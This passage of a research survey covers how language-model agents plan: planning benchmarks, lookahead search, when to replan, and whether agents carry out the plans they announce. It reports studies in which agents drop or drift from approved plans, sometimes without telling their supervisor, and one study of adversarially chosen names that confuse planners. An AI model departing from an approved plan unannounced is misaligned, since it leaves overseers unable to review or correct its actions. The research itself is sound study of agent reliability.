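| GPT-5 | Language model | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA | Classical planner | 204 | Unaffected |

A language model with no outside help solved more of these problems than any of the three classical planners. Its lead of 11 problems is small given that each model had only one attempt, and another run might reverse it. Even so, language models can now write valid plans for problems like these.

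GPT-5 and LAMA tied overall, but their results differed widely between domains. GPT-5 solved 50 more problems than LAMA across two domains, one about making sandwiches for children with allergies and one about collecting spanners to tighten nuts. It solved 49 fewer in the other six combined. In one of those six, which involves rovers, LAMA solved 34 problems and GPT-5 solved 14. Someone choosing a planner for a particular job would learn more from the results on similar problems than from the totals.

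Several of the models' plans had more than 500 steps. If a model made one random mistake per 700 steps on average, about half of its 500-step plans would fail, so plans this long require a very low error rate. But many of the steps repeat a pattern, which probably makes them easier than 500 unrelated decisions.

With random names, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 14 fewer problems and GPT-5 solved 53 fewer. GPT-5 clearly still relied on what the words meant, though far less than GPT-4 had. Most agents work with tools that have meaningful names, so the lower scores are more useful for judging how the models reason than for predicting how they will perform in practice.

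Classical planners still need much less hardware. LAMA ran on one processor core with eight gigabytes of memory, while DeepSeek R1, an open model in the same test, needs over a thousand gigabytes. LAMA also never returns an invalid plan. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on 115 problems, and someone without a validator would have had trouble telling its invalid plans from its valid ones.

In *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026) measured how efficient such plans are. They built Blocksworld problems in which a growing number of goal blocks, each buried in its own tower, had to end up in a single stack. Gemini 3 Pro found the shortest possible plan for some problems with more than 100 goal blocks, while LAMA reached only about 25. But LAMA had only 60 seconds per problem, compared with 30 minutes in Corrêa and colleagues' test. The problems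 also suited a simple routine of digging out each goal block in turn and putting it on the stack. When Bohnet and colleagues put two goal blocks in each tower, Gemini's success rate stayed at about 58%, but its valid plans were typically 25–35% longer than necessary.

### PlanBench in 2026

Scores on Mystery Blocksworld now vary widely. In *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), models wrote plans directly for 600 problems. GPT-5.2 solved 6.2%, DeepSeek-R1 solved 43.3%, Claude 4.6 solved 60.5% and GLM-5 solved 82.0%. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), which now includes 2026 models, GPT-5.4 solved 33.3% and Gemini 3 Flash solved 97.0%. La Malfa and colleagues' figures are rougher, because they used 50 problems per run and had another language model judge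 the answers. When they had GPT-5.4's answers on seven sets of tasks judged again, its scores changed by 6.8 points on average.

Surprisingly, GPT-5.2 did much worse than o1-preview had in 2024. Differences in how much reasoning the experimenters allowed may explain part of the gap. Either way, a model's release date is a poor predictor of its score on this test.

Both papers also tested having a model translate the problem into PDDL and a classical planner do the search. Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Llama 3.1-8B, for the translation. Combined with the planner, it scored 87.3%, more than any of the larger models working alone. With a planner and validator, GPT-5.4 rose from 33.3% to 100%. Gemini 3 Flash gained almost nothing on Mystery Blocksworld, and on a set of difficult box-pushing puzzles it did worse with the planner (68%) than without it (76%). Kambhampati's division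 of labour therefore still helps a model that plans badly, but it can reduce the performance of one that plans well.

Models solve fewer planning problems when names are chosen to confuse them than when names are random. In *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, Obadinma and Zhu (2026) trained a small model to invent confusing names. DeepSeek-R1 solved 89% of Blocksworld problems with ordinary names, 56% with random English words and 33% with the invented names. When asked only to work out what the invented names stood for, R1 got most of them right, so it seems to have had trouble decoding the names and planning at the same time.

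Obadinma and Zhu also compared whole plans with ReAct on the same tasks. With ordinary names, R1 solved 89% of Blocksworld problems by writing the whole plan and 64% with ReAct. On a grid task that required finding a key and opening a door, it solved 83% with whole plans and 99% with ReAct. OpenAI's o4-mini showed the same pattern with smaller gaps. The tasks may differ because a legal move in Blocksworld can bury a block that the agent will need later, while on the grid the agent benefits from seeing its position after every move. The ReAct agent also had a limited number of turns, which may have hurt it on longer block problems.

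*PlanningBench* (2026) scores plans against a checklist of requirements. GPT-5.4, at its highest reasoning setting, met 92% of the requirements on average, but it met all of them in only 63% of tasks. A person reviewing one of the failed plans might have to read many correct steps to find the one that needs changing.

### What the problems leave out

These results remove one objection to global planning, since some models can now write long plans that are correct from start to finish. They provide little evidence of how well such plans work when something unexpected happens, because classical planning assumes that only one agent acts, every action has exactly the effects in its description, and the planner knows every relevant fact at the start. In the room-booking example, the description would have included the other team's Thursday booking of 4B, and a competent planner would have booked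 5A. A validator also checks only the plan, not whether an agent follows it.

The goal in these problems is also unambiguous. If it involved "everyone", for example, it would already list each person by name. Howey and colleagues noted in 2004 that real goals can be political, ambiguous, secret or liable to change, and that no planning language could express some of them. For those, a person had to write the plan, and VAL could check only whether it would run.

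La Malfa and colleagues found a small example of this in a different set of tests, which asks for travel itineraries with a given number of days in each city. The official answers count a travel day as a day in both cities. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini counted it only for the departure city, which is a reasonable reading, and lost marks. On the same itineraries, GPT-5.4 scored 5.3% alone and 3.3% with the planner and validator. Formal checking can't correct a misreading that is already in the formal description. A person could have resolved the ambiguity by answering one question, but the system runs without human intervention.

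PlanBench includes a replanning test. Partway through a plan, the block in the hand lands on top of another block, and the model must write a new plan from there. GPT-4 succeeded in 48.1% of cases, compared with 34.3% when it planned from scratch. However, the prompt told it exactly what had changed, so the test leaves out the hardest part, which is noticing the change.

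## Graph search and Crafter: how far ahead and how often to plan

In PlanBench's replanning test, the researchers decided when the model had to write a new plan. A working agent has to decide that itself, along with how many steps to think through before it acts. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies how far ahead agents need to look, using agents that search a graph of facts. *Learning When to Plan* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2026) studies how often agents should plan, using a graph puzzle and Crafter, a survival game modelled on Minecraft.

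### A trap at the first step

A knowledge graph stores facts as links between things. The film *Jaws*, for example, has a "directed by" link to Steven Spielberg, who has a "place of birth" link to Cincinnati. The agents in Wang and colleagues' experiments answered questions by following such links, typically one to four of them. Each agent had full information about where the links led, and its part of the graph always contained a route to the answer, so failures came from the agent's choices rather than missing facts.

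Wang and colleagues argue that an agent that reasons one step at a time, as ReAct does, follows a greedy policy. In state s, it scores every available action a and takes the one with the highest score:

π(s) = argmaxₐ r(s, a, s′),

where s′ is the state that the action leads to. The score covers this step only, so it leaves out anything that the step makes possible or impossible later.

Suppose an agent must find out where the director of *Jaws* was born. Because the question asks for a place, the agent gives higher scores to links that lead to places. It earns a reward of 10 for reaching Cincinnati and nothing for any other step.

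| First link | How good it looks | Reward now | Best reward one step later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filming location | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Setting of the story | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Country of origin | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Directed by | 0.3 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The greedy agent follows "filming location" to Martha's Vineyard. If this small graph has no way back, its total reward is zero.

Wang and colleagues prove three propositions about traps like this. The first is that a greedy choice can be arbitrarily bad. Even if Cincinnati were worth a million points, the greedy agent would still get nothing.

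Second, a wider search doesn't solve the problem. Beam search keeps several partial routes instead of one, but it ranks them by how good their steps have looked so far. A beam of two would keep "filming location" and "setting of the story" and drop "directed by". A beam of four would find the answer here, but for any fixed width there is a graph with enough dead ends that look good early on to fill the beam.

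Third, one step of true lookahead can be enough. If an agent simulates each first link and the best step after it, then adds up the rewards, it gets 0 for the three places and 10 for "directed by".

Lookahead has the same weakness for rewards beyond its range, as Wang and colleagues show in an appendix. In some tasks of H steps, an agent that adds up rewards over the next k steps misses at least ⌊(H − 1)/(k + 1)⌋ rewards of the largest size. In a 21-step task of this kind, an agent with a three-step lookahead misses at least five of these rewards, each placed one step beyond its range.

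### How FLARE looks ahead

FLARE, the method that Wang and colleagues propose, simulates possible futures before each action. A language model first suggests up to eight actions. The agent then runs 16 simulations, each up to three steps deep. To choose which branch to explore next, it picks the action with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + c √(log N(s) / (N(s, a) + 1)).

Q(s, a) is the average score of the simulated routes that went through action a. N(s) is the number of simulations that passed through state s, N(s, a) is the number of those that then took action a, and c is a constant, here 1.4. The second term favours actions the agent has hardly tried. Suppose eight of ten simulations went through one action, with an average score of 0.6, and two went through another, with an average of 0.5. The formula gives 1.31 for the first and 1.73 for the second, so the next simulation takes the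 second action.

FLARE simulates several steps ahead before each action. A language model scores each simulated route as a whole by comparing it with others, and that score is passed back to every action on the route. If two routes that begin with the link "directed by" score 0.9 and 0.7, the link gets their average, 0.8, even if it looked unpromising on its own. When the simulations are finished, the agent takes only the best first action, observes the new state and starts again.

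To see how each strategy goes wrong, Wang and colleagues marked some first steps as traps. A step counted as a trap if it looked like one of the best actions but led to a point where the answer was unreachable or much further away. They also recorded when each agent first left the best route and how often it still reached the answer.

| Strategy | Took a trap first | First error (average step) | Reached the answer after an error |
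|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, one step at a time | 55.6% | 1.6 | 5.4% |
| Beam search | 71.9% | 2.0 | 11.4% |
| Two-step lookahead | 23.6% | 2.8 | 22.4% |
| FLARE | 17.8% | 3.2 | 29.7% |

FLARE recovered more than five times as often as the greedy agent, but it still failed after about 70% of its first errors. These recovery rates aren't directly comparable, because each strategy was recovering from its own mistakes. In a more direct test, the researchers chose the agents' first step. When that step was correct, the strategies did about equally well, and when it was a trap, all of them failed. So lookahead seems to help mainly by avoiding early mistakes. In a task like this, a person who could correct only one action should correct the first.

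The trap figures are hard to reconcile with the overall accuracy. On WebQSP, one of the three question sets, the greedy agent took a trap 51.8% of the time and recovered from 6.1% of its errors. At those rates it could have answered at most about 51% of the questions correctly, but the lowest accuracy Wang and colleagues report for it on that set is 73.8%. The two measurements probably cover different questions, so the table is better evidence of how the strategies rank than of how common traps are.

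The strategies rank in nearly the same order on accuracy. On CWQ, the set with longer routes, average accuracy across four models and two agent designs was 59.8% for the greedy agent, 63.3% for beam search, 66.5% for two-step lookahead and 71.8% for FLARE. With FLARE, the small model Llama 3.1-8B beat a greedy GPT-4o in five of six comparisons and almost tied in the sixth. FLARE used about 21,000 tokens per question.

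Wang and colleagues read 50 failed runs for each strategy and question set. Most greedy failures came from an early step that looked promising, while FLARE more often looped or stopped too soon. A person supervising FLARE would spend less time correcting its direction and more time telling it when to stop or keep going.

### Does step-by-step reasoning ignore the future?

The propositions depend on scores that can be poor estimates of future reward. If the score for each action were the best total reward still obtainable after it, a greedy choice would be optimal. In the proofs, Wang and colleagues fix the scores first and then build a graph in which the greedy choice is not optimal. This shows that every way of scoring single steps fails in some possible environment, but it doesn't show how often a particular model fails this way in ordinary tasks.

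A language model's reasoning can also look ahead. ReAct's knife-cleaning agent planned the whole household task in its first thought, and a model asked about the director of *Jaws* would probably think to look up the director. Wang and colleagues' own results provide some evidence for this. On 200 ALFWorld tasks, ReAct alone succeeded in 61.3% and ReAct with FLARE in 77.8%. But an agent that had learned to think before acting through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, reached 77.4% without any explicit search, a difference of less than one task. Wang and colleagues class this agent as having partial lookahead, which seems fair, but it means that the real contrast is between looking ahead and not looking ahead, and reasoning can do either.

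In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether models use the lookahead in their reasoning. They had 27 models play four-in-a-row on a four-by-nine board. For the 14 models whose full reasoning was available, they used GPT-5 to turn each passage of reasoning into a tree of the moves considered in it. The models looked 1.0 to 3.5 moves ahead on average, compared with an estimated four to six for human players.

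The researchers then tried to predict each model's move from its tree. For every model they fitted, a formula that used only the position right after each candidate move did better than one that used the whole tree. When the two formulas disagreed and one was right, it was the one-move formula 1,236 times and the whole-tree formula 512 times. When the researchers deleted paragraphs of reasoning, the shallow parts also mattered most to the final move.

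This is good support for Wang and colleagues, because it shows that a model can write down a sequence of future moves and then mostly ignore it. But the tree analysis left out models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, whose developers release only summaries of the models' reasoning. A board game against an opponent also differs from a task in which the agent controls every step. In the planning competition problems, some models wrote valid plans of more than 500 steps, which would be very hard to do by picking whatever looked best at each step.

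Wang and colleagues ran their graph experiments on Llama 3.1-8B, Llama 3.1-70B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o, all from 2024. Otani and colleagues tested 2025 models on some of the same question sets, though with different tools. With these newer models, whole plans did no better than working step by step on questions that need long chains of lookups. They should have done better if working step by step made the models badly short-sighted. This doesn't test FLARE, because planners that write the whole plan can't see results in advance either, but it suggests that the greedy description fits newer models less well.

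FLARE is limited in practice because it needs a way to simulate actions. Sending forty invitations is harder to undo than following a link in a graph. *Self-Improving Agents with World Model Predictive Paths* (2026) describes an agent that uses a world model to predict the results of several candidate actions. The agent compares them, chooses one, and repeats the process from the new state. This avoids real consequences during the search, but a wrong prediction can make a bad action look good.

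### When a new plan is worth its cost

FLARE plans afresh before every action. Paglieri and colleagues ask whether an agent should do this. In their framework, it should write a new plan only if the expected gain exceeds the cost. With c for everything the agent currently has in its prompt, the gain is

A = E[V(c, new plan) − V(c, old plan)],

where V is the total future reward that the agent can expect if it follows the plan. The cost has three parts:

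C = C(tokens) + C(delay) + C(instability).

The token cost grows with the length of the plan. Delay matters when the world keeps moving while the model is thinking. Instability is the harm done by changing course too often, which Paglieri and colleagues write as

C(instability) = k · f · (1 − Q),

where f is how often the agent plans, Q is the average quality of its plans on a scale from 0 to 1, and k is a constant. Frequent planning does little harm if the plans are good, and a lot if they are poor.

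Suppose that an agent can expect 5 points from its current plan and 5.2 from a new one, and that the effort of planning is equivalent to losing 0.5 points. It should keep its current plan. If a monster then appears, the old plan may be worth only 3 points and a new one 4.5, so replanning is worth the effort. Plans also lose value gradually as circumstances change, and detailed plans go out of date faster than general ones.

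The framework describes what a well-trained agent should approximate, though the agent never calculates these quantities. Some of the terms are hard to measure. Researchers can count tokens, and delay has no effect in Paglieri and colleagues' games because the games wait for the agent's turn. Paglieri and colleagues measure instability indirectly, by how often an agent goes back to where it was two steps earlier.

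### Planning too often

In Crafter, the agent gathers food and materials, makes tools, fights monsters and can unlock 22 achievements. In the graph puzzle, called POGS, it must find a target point but sees only the connections near its current position, so it keeps meeting dead ends. Paglieri and colleagues ran Llama 3.3-70B on both without training it for either game. They told it never to plan, to plan at every step, or to plan at fixed intervals, and ran 100 randomly generated games of each kind.

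These are some of the results in Crafter, where a score of 1 is the maximum:

| When the agent planned | Score | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.343 | 560 |
| Every four steps | 0.379 | 11,511 |
| Every step | 0.349 | 38,836 |

Planning at every step used about 69 times as many tokens as never planning, for almost the same score. In POGS, the agent also did best when it planned at intermediate intervals. It backtracked most when it planned at every step, which suggests that it kept changing its plan, but it also backtracked a lot when it never planned. Occasional planning seems to keep an agent moving in one direction, while constant planning gives it repeated chances to change course. Paglieri and colleagues suggest that long prompts may add to the problem by drawing attention away from the most important information.

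Describing ReAct as an agent that always plans is only partly fair, because the agent in the knife example wrote a thought only about once every three actions. The finding is evidence against making a model write a plan before every action, but not against having it look at the result of each action, since all the agents in these tests did that.

The best interval also depends on the model. The smaller Llama 3.1-8B got sharply worse in Crafter as it planned more. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the strongest model tested, did better in POGS when it never planned, or planned every 16 steps (usually only once), than when it planned more often. Paglieri and colleagues suspect that POGS was too easy for Gemini to need plans. Planning at every step also hurt Gemini in Crafter, partly because it sometimes confused the markers around its plans with those it had learned to use for its reasoning.

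As an alternative, Paglieri and colleagues told the models to plan only when necessary, but the models tended to plan either always or never.

### Training a small agent to choose when to plan

They therefore trained Llama 3.1-8B to choose when to plan. The 70B model first played 1,024 games of Crafter, planning every 2 to 12 steps. The 8B model learned to imitate these games, including when to write a plan and when just to act. It was then trained with reinforcement learning, where at each step it could either write a new plan before acting or continue with the old one.

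The trained agent scored 0.387 and wrote 85% fewer tokens than the untrained 70B model, whose best score was 0.379. The difference in score is equivalent to less than a fifth of one achievement, and only the smaller model had been trained on the game. A fairer comparison is with an 8B agent that had the same two stages of training but no plans. It scored 0.298, so learning to plan made a considerable difference.

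The imitation stage was essential. When the researchers went straight to reinforcement learning, the agent that could plan scored 0.210, less than the 0.274 of the agent that couldn't. Its plans averaged more than 10,000 tokens of output in total and apparently hurt its performance.

GPT-5 mini judged that even the successful agent completed only 20% of its plans within 15 steps and replaced another 41% for a good reason, such as a new threat. The agent neither finished the other 39% in that time nor had a clear reason to drop them. Someone reading a plan would learn what the agent intended at that moment, but couldn't rely on it to predict the next 15 steps.

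Paglieri and colleagues also tried penalizing the agent for every token of planning. It wrote fewer and shorter plans, and its score hardly changed. They think the model had absorbed much of the planning into its weights. That would save money but leave a supervisor with less to read and correct.

### PilotRL and planning at every step

In *PilotRL*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models of similar size to use a global plan and rewrite its remaining steps after every action. A single model both plans and executes.

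PilotRL trains a model in three stages. The model first learns to follow plans written by DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, then learns to write better plans, and finally practises both together. Without training, Llama 3.1-8B averaged 41.7 on six sets of games and household tasks with ReAct prompts and 47.3 with prompts for a revisable global plan. Ordinary reinforcement learning without a global plan raised the average to 63.3, and PilotRL raised it to 70.4. So most of the improvement over ReAct came from training, and the global plan added another 7.1 points. Splitting the work between two separately trained copies of the model lowered the score to 65.5, probably because the planner and executor hadn't learned to work together.

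Lu and colleagues also varied how often the trained model revised its plan, using BabyAI, a set of tasks in a grid of rooms:

| Plan revised | Tasks completed | Average steps taken |
|---|---|---|
| Every five steps | 53.3% | 24.5 |
| Every two steps | 62.6% | 18.2 |
| Every step | 68.2% | 15.8 |

This is the opposite of what Paglieri and colleagues found with Llama 3.3-70B. The most likely reason is that Lu and colleagues had trained their model to revise at every step, so the other settings were unfamiliar to it. Another possible explanation, based on the instability formula, is that training improved the plans, and frequent planning does less harm when plans are good. PilotRL also edits a plan already in use, which may help. Together, the two results suggest that no single interval is best for all agents, and that an interval found with one model shouldn't be used with another without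 testing.

PilotRL's scores warrant some caution because DeepSeek-V3 simulated the environment during training and also judged whether the agents had succeeded. People checked 30 judgments for each model and task set and agreed with about 98% of them. This supports the scoring, but it doesn't show that the simulated environments behaved like the real ones.

Neither Crafter nor BabyAI penalises an agent for thinking slowly, but a robot may have to act before its planner has finished. *When Replanning Becomes the Bottleneck* (2026) points out that a robot's replanning prompt grows during a task, which makes each new plan slower to produce. It proposes a controller that decides whether to call the planner and how much time and text the call may use.

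An agent can also wait for a sign of trouble before replanning. *Towards Long-horizon Embodied Agents with Tool-Aligned Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) compares a robot system that replans in response to progress signals with one in which a model checks the scene every five steps. After the initial plan, the first needed between 0.2 and 2 model calls per task and the second between 57 and 110, depending on the robot's control model. When the first system replanned, the robot then succeeded in 34% to 61% of cases. The survey *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026) still lists the timing of replanning as an open problem and says a fixed interval is unlikely to solve it. It recommends measuring delays, wasted actions and interventions as well as success.

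### Plans written by a person

People can also direct Paglieri and colleagues' agent by writing a plan in place of the model's own, and the agent works out the individual moves. In one game, a person told the agent to go east and look for iron, then find a place for a crafting table and a furnace, put them close together, and finally make an iron pickaxe and mine a diamond. The agent did so and completed the game, whereas it never collected a diamond on its own.

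In another game, a person had the agent kill a skeleton in a cave and then block the entrance with stone to survive the night. The agent had never built a shelter like this in training. The plans gave it a strategy it lacked, though it could already make the moves.

The diamond run came after about 20 attempts, so it shows that success is possible but not how likely it is. As with editing a ReAct agent's thoughts, the person had to know the task and follow the run closely. This continuous supervision is still much less work than choosing every move, and it helps most when the person knows a better strategy than the agent does.

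It also works only if the agent can follow instructions. The agent followed human plans more reliably after reinforcement learning than after imitation alone, and made fewer mistakes in combat. It still made errors that a better plan wouldn't have prevented. In one of its own games, it wrote a sensible plan to craft an item and then failed because it hadn't made sure a furnace was within reach.

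## Do agents carry out the plans they announce?

A manager who approves a plan expects the agent to follow it. Paglieri and colleagues' Crafter agent often didn't follow its own plans to the end, but it had been trained to replan whenever that seemed useful. Oota, Herrera and colleagues studied the question more broadly in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, running three open-weight models (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B) on four sets of tasks, three times each with different random seeds. The tasks were ALFWorld's household games, SWE-bench Verified (500 problems reported in real software projects, which the agent must fix by changing the code), and two sets of website tasks, Mind2Web and WebArena.

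Each model ran in three setups. The first was a plain reactive loop. In the second, the model wrote a plan and the harness added it to the same loop's prompt, but nothing made the agent follow it. In the third, an executor enforced the plan, with a different executor for each of four plan types.

A predefined plan is a fixed list of steps, as in ReWOO. With a sequential plan, the agent carries out one step, looks at the result and may rewrite the remaining steps. A hierarchical plan splits the task into subgoals, which a coordinating model assigns to workers. With a search plan, the model writes as many as four plans, the harness carries out each one from a fresh start, and a judging model picks the best run.

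### How often agents kept to the plan

To measure how well the agents in the second setup followed their plans, a program matched the planned steps to the actions. It counted a plan as kept only if every step that called for an action appeared in the planned order, though the agent could do other things in between. These are the shares of plans kept, in per cent, from the lowest to the highest of the three models:

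| Tasks | All plans | 4–5 steps | 6–7 steps | 8–10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 21.5–27.4 | 36.5–49.6 | 4.8–21.4 | 0–1.2 |
| Mind2Web | 28.2–44.6 | 24.8–39.2 | 13.4–31.2 | 8.6–12.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 12.1–25.4 | 13.3–25.6 | 4.1–15.5 | 5.6–21.2 |
| WebArena | 42.2–67.9 | 59.1–68.7 | 39.7–64.1 | 18.4–52.3 |

On three of the four sets, the agents broke most of their plans. The paper's abstract gives the share of plans they followed on those three as 22–45%, but the detailed results include a rate of 12.1%, for Gemma on SWE-bench.

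The all-or-nothing test accounts for some of the fall with plan length. If an agent had an 80% chance of carrying out each step, it would carry out 41% of four-step plans and 17% of eight-step plans in full. The fall on ALFWorld is much steeper. One possible reason is that the harness stopped every run after 24 actions, so an agent could run out of actions before finishing a long plan.

The test also penalises some sensible behaviour. In one printed run, the agent had to heat a tomato and throw it away. Its plan listed one route for finding the tomato in the fridge and another for finding it on a countertop. The agent opened the fridge, then moved on to the countertop and took a tomato there, as a person would have done. It could not have carried out both routes in full with one tomato. The agent went wrong later, when it spent most of its remaining actions opening, closing and examining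 the microwave. It never reached the garbage can in the 20 actions shown.

Sequential plans have a similar problem. By definition the agent may revise them, but the program still compares its actions with the original steps.

Two people independently judged 100 of the ALFWorld runs. They agreed on 71, when chance would have produced about 55 agreements. This gives a kappa of 0.35, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The program's kappa was 0.31 with one person and 0.34 with the other. It therefore agreed with each person about as well as they agreed with each other, but people often disagree about whether an agent followed its plan. The percentages in the table are more useful for comparing short plans with long ones than as exact rates.

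### What enforcement did for success

These are DeepSeek-V4's success rates, in per cent:

| Setup | ALFWorld | SWE-bench Verified | WebArena | Mind2Web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain loop | 44.0 | 38.4 | 45.5 | 5.8 |
| Same loop, plan in the prompt | 48.0 | 36.0 | 47.2 | 3.8 |
| Predefined, enforced | 55.6 | 37.2 | 37.2 | 4.8 |
| Sequential, enforced | 63.3 | 39.5 | 38.9 | 5.3 |
| Hierarchical, enforced | 84.0 | 44.2 | 53.7 | 4.1 |
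| Search, enforced | 91.8 | 40.0 | 58.0 | 5.7 |

Putting a plan in the prompt made little difference. Enforcing a plan improved scores greatly on ALFWorld, by a few points on SWE-bench, and not at all on Mind2Web. Oota and colleagues conclude that a plan needs an executor that matches its structure.

That conclusion is too broad for these numbers. The predefined and sequential executors also enforced their plans, yet they scored 8 to 10 points lower on WebArena than the loop that was free to ignore its plan. The two types that did well, hierarchical and search, also call the model more often and generally use more tokens. Oota and colleagues point out that more tokens didn't always mean more success, since search beat hierarchical planning on ALFWorld with fewer. Still, the advantage of these two executors seems to come more from how they use the extra calls, such as splitting up the work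 or comparing attempts, than from following a plan.

The plain loop was also a weak baseline. Its 44% on ALFWorld is lower than ReAct's average with PaLM-540B in 2022. The limit of 24 actions may be partly responsible, especially on SWE-bench. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) allowed up to 300 steps on the same 500 problems, and its biggest model typically took 70 or more turns when given a large context window.

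Search also has the advantage of making several attempts at each task, 3.35 on average. To check how much this matters, Oota and colleagues ran the plain loop three times per task and had the same judge choose among the runs. On ALFWorld, DeepSeek-V4 scored 52.6% this way, compared with 91.8% for search. Even if the judge had always picked a successful run when there was one, the score would have been only 60.0%. Extra attempts therefore don't explain the ALFWorld result. On SWE-bench, however, three plain runs and a judge scored slightly higher than search (41.0% against 40.0%).

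Like FLARE, search also works only where the agent can try out actions without real consequences.

### Choosing a plan type

No plan type was best everywhere. Gemma did best with hierarchical plans on ALFWorld and predefined plans on Mind2Web. This suggests that an agent could gain by choosing the right type for each task. Let m(i, p) be 1 if plan type p solves task i and 0 if it doesn't. With N tasks, the possible gain from perfect choices is

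H = (1/N) Σᵢ maxₚ m(i, p) − maxₚ (1/N) Σᵢ m(i, p).

H is the score from always picking a type that works, when one exists, minus the score of the best single type. For DeepSeek-V4 on SWE-bench, these scores are 55.2% and 44.2%, so H is 11 points.

But luck inflates H. Suppose two plan types each have an independent 50% chance of solving any task. Neither suits any task better than the other, yet 75% of tasks will be solved by at least one of them, so H is 25 points. Trying one type twice would also solve 75%.

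To check whether the apparent benefit of matching plan types to tasks came from extra attempts, Oota and colleagues ran the best single type three times and counted a task as solved if any run succeeded. DeepSeek-V4 reached 53.8% on SWE-bench and 97.8% on ALFWorld, where choosing the ideal type for each task scored 95.3%. Across ALFWorld, Mind2Web and SWE-bench, three runs of one type came within 2.7 points of the ideal choice for every model tested. Most of the apparent benefit therefore came from the extra attempts.

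The models were also poor at choosing a plan type. When DeepSeek-V4 made the choice itself, it scored 72.1% on ALFWorld, about 20 points less than if it had always picked search. The researchers then shuffled its choices among the tasks, which kept its overall preferences but removed any fit between a task and its plan type. The shuffled choices scored 74.5%. The real choices were not reliably better than shuffled ones for any model on any task set. Letting DeepSeek-V4 think longer before choosing lowered its ALFWorld score to 65.6%, but letting it think longer and also giving it eight worked examples raised the score to 81.2%.

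A sensible-looking plan is also weak evidence that the agent will succeed. A judging model scored the ALFWorld plans from 0 to 3 for quality, seeing only the goal, the available tools and the plan. DeepSeek-V4's search plans had the lowest average score (2.53) but the highest success rate. Within each plan type, the correlation between a plan's score and its success was never stronger than 0.18, so the scores accounted for at most about 3% of the variation in outcomes. Many plans scored close to the maximum, which makes a strong correlation hard to find, and a person who knows the task would notice things this judge couldn't.

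### Abandoned plans in incident diagnosis

In *Think Locally, Explain Globally*, Jha, Arora and colleagues (2026) studied agents diagnosing the causes of IT failures. They used ITBench, a set of simulated failures with logs, measurements and alerts, and ran the agents in a reactive loop built on Codex. Claude Opus 4.5 and o4-mini each abandoned their stated investigation plans in more than half of cases.

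Jha and colleagues give three reasons why agents didn't carry out their plans. Some agents never revised the plan when new evidence arrived, so it filled up with outdated steps. Some forgot earlier steps as the prompt grew. Others decided too soon that they had found the cause and skipped the remaining checks. The researchers don't report how common each reason was, which matters because they call for different responses. Dropping an outdated step is reasonable, though the agent should have revised the plan. Skipping a check that still applies can lead to a wrong diagnosis.

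To fix this, they had ordinary code control the investigation instead of the model. The code keeps a list of components to examine and chooses which comes next. The model is given the evidence for one component at a time and labels it as healthy, a cause, a symptom or unclear. If a label changes, the code has the model re-examine the neighbouring components.

Jha and colleagues illustrate this with a flash sale that overloads a chain of four services until the database at the end runs out of memory. An agent that stopped at the database, the apparent cause, would tell the engineers to restart it, but the memory would fill up again. When the model checks again, it detects that requests to the database had risen by 30% and relabels the database as a symptom. The code then traces the problem back along the chain to the sale.

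The researchers also wrote the same procedure into a reactive agent's prompt and left the agent to follow it unaided. The table gives the share of true causes that each model identified in at least two of three runs, in per cent:

| Model | Reactive loop | Procedure in the prompt | Procedure enforced by code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 11.4 | 2.9 | 88.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.3 | 0.0 | 94.3 |
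| Kimi K2 | 28.6 | 0.0 | 88.6 |

Models asked to manage the procedure themselves did worse than models given no such procedure. Jha and colleagues think that keeping track of the investigation while reasoning about causes was too much at once. The test covers only 35 failures, and the code also selects and packages the evidence for each decision, so enforcing the procedure may not explain all of the improvement. But the differences are far larger than those between Oota and colleagues' setups on SWE-bench.

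However, the code enforces a method of investigation rather than a fixed list of steps, and that method includes revising earlier conclusions. Without the rule that sends components back for another look, GPT-5.1's score fell from 88.6% to 82.9%.

### Drift and revision

An agent that departs from its plan may be revising it or drifting from it, and a count of broken plans does not distinguish between the two. Suppose the manager in the room-booking example has approved a plan to book room 4B, confirm the guest list with her and send the invitations. An agent that finds 4B taken and books 5A instead has revised the plan because of something it learned, whereas one that books 4B but sends the invitations without confirming the list has drifted.

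One way to separate them is to ask whether the situation called for a new plan, and whether the agent then followed it. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025), a framework for evaluating agents' goals, plans and actions, lets an agent get full marks for following its plan after a change, provided that replanning was necessary and the agent carried out the revised plan exactly. Whether the agent announces the change also matters to someone who has approved the plan. The manager can object to 5A if she hears about it, but her approval means little if the agent departs from the plan without telling her.

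Completing a plan does not guarantee success. With enforced sequential plans, DeepSeek-V4 completed every planned step on ALFWorld but solved 63.3% of the games. With hierarchical plans, it completed the whole plan in 37.1% of games but solved 84.0%. The hierarchical plans had about 13 steps, some of which must have been unnecessary.

Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, examined departures from plans in 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a harness for fixing software. Its standard prompt tells the model to find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, fix the code, and check the fix. The researchers scored each run for compliance:

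PC = (PPC × POC × PPF)^(1/3).

PPC is the share of the planned phases that the agent carried out, and POC is the share that it first reached in the right order. PPF falls below 1 if the agent adds phases that aren't in the plan. An agent that finds the code, changes it and submits the result without any tests gets 0.5 for PPC, 0.5 for POC and 1 for PPF, or 0.63 overall.

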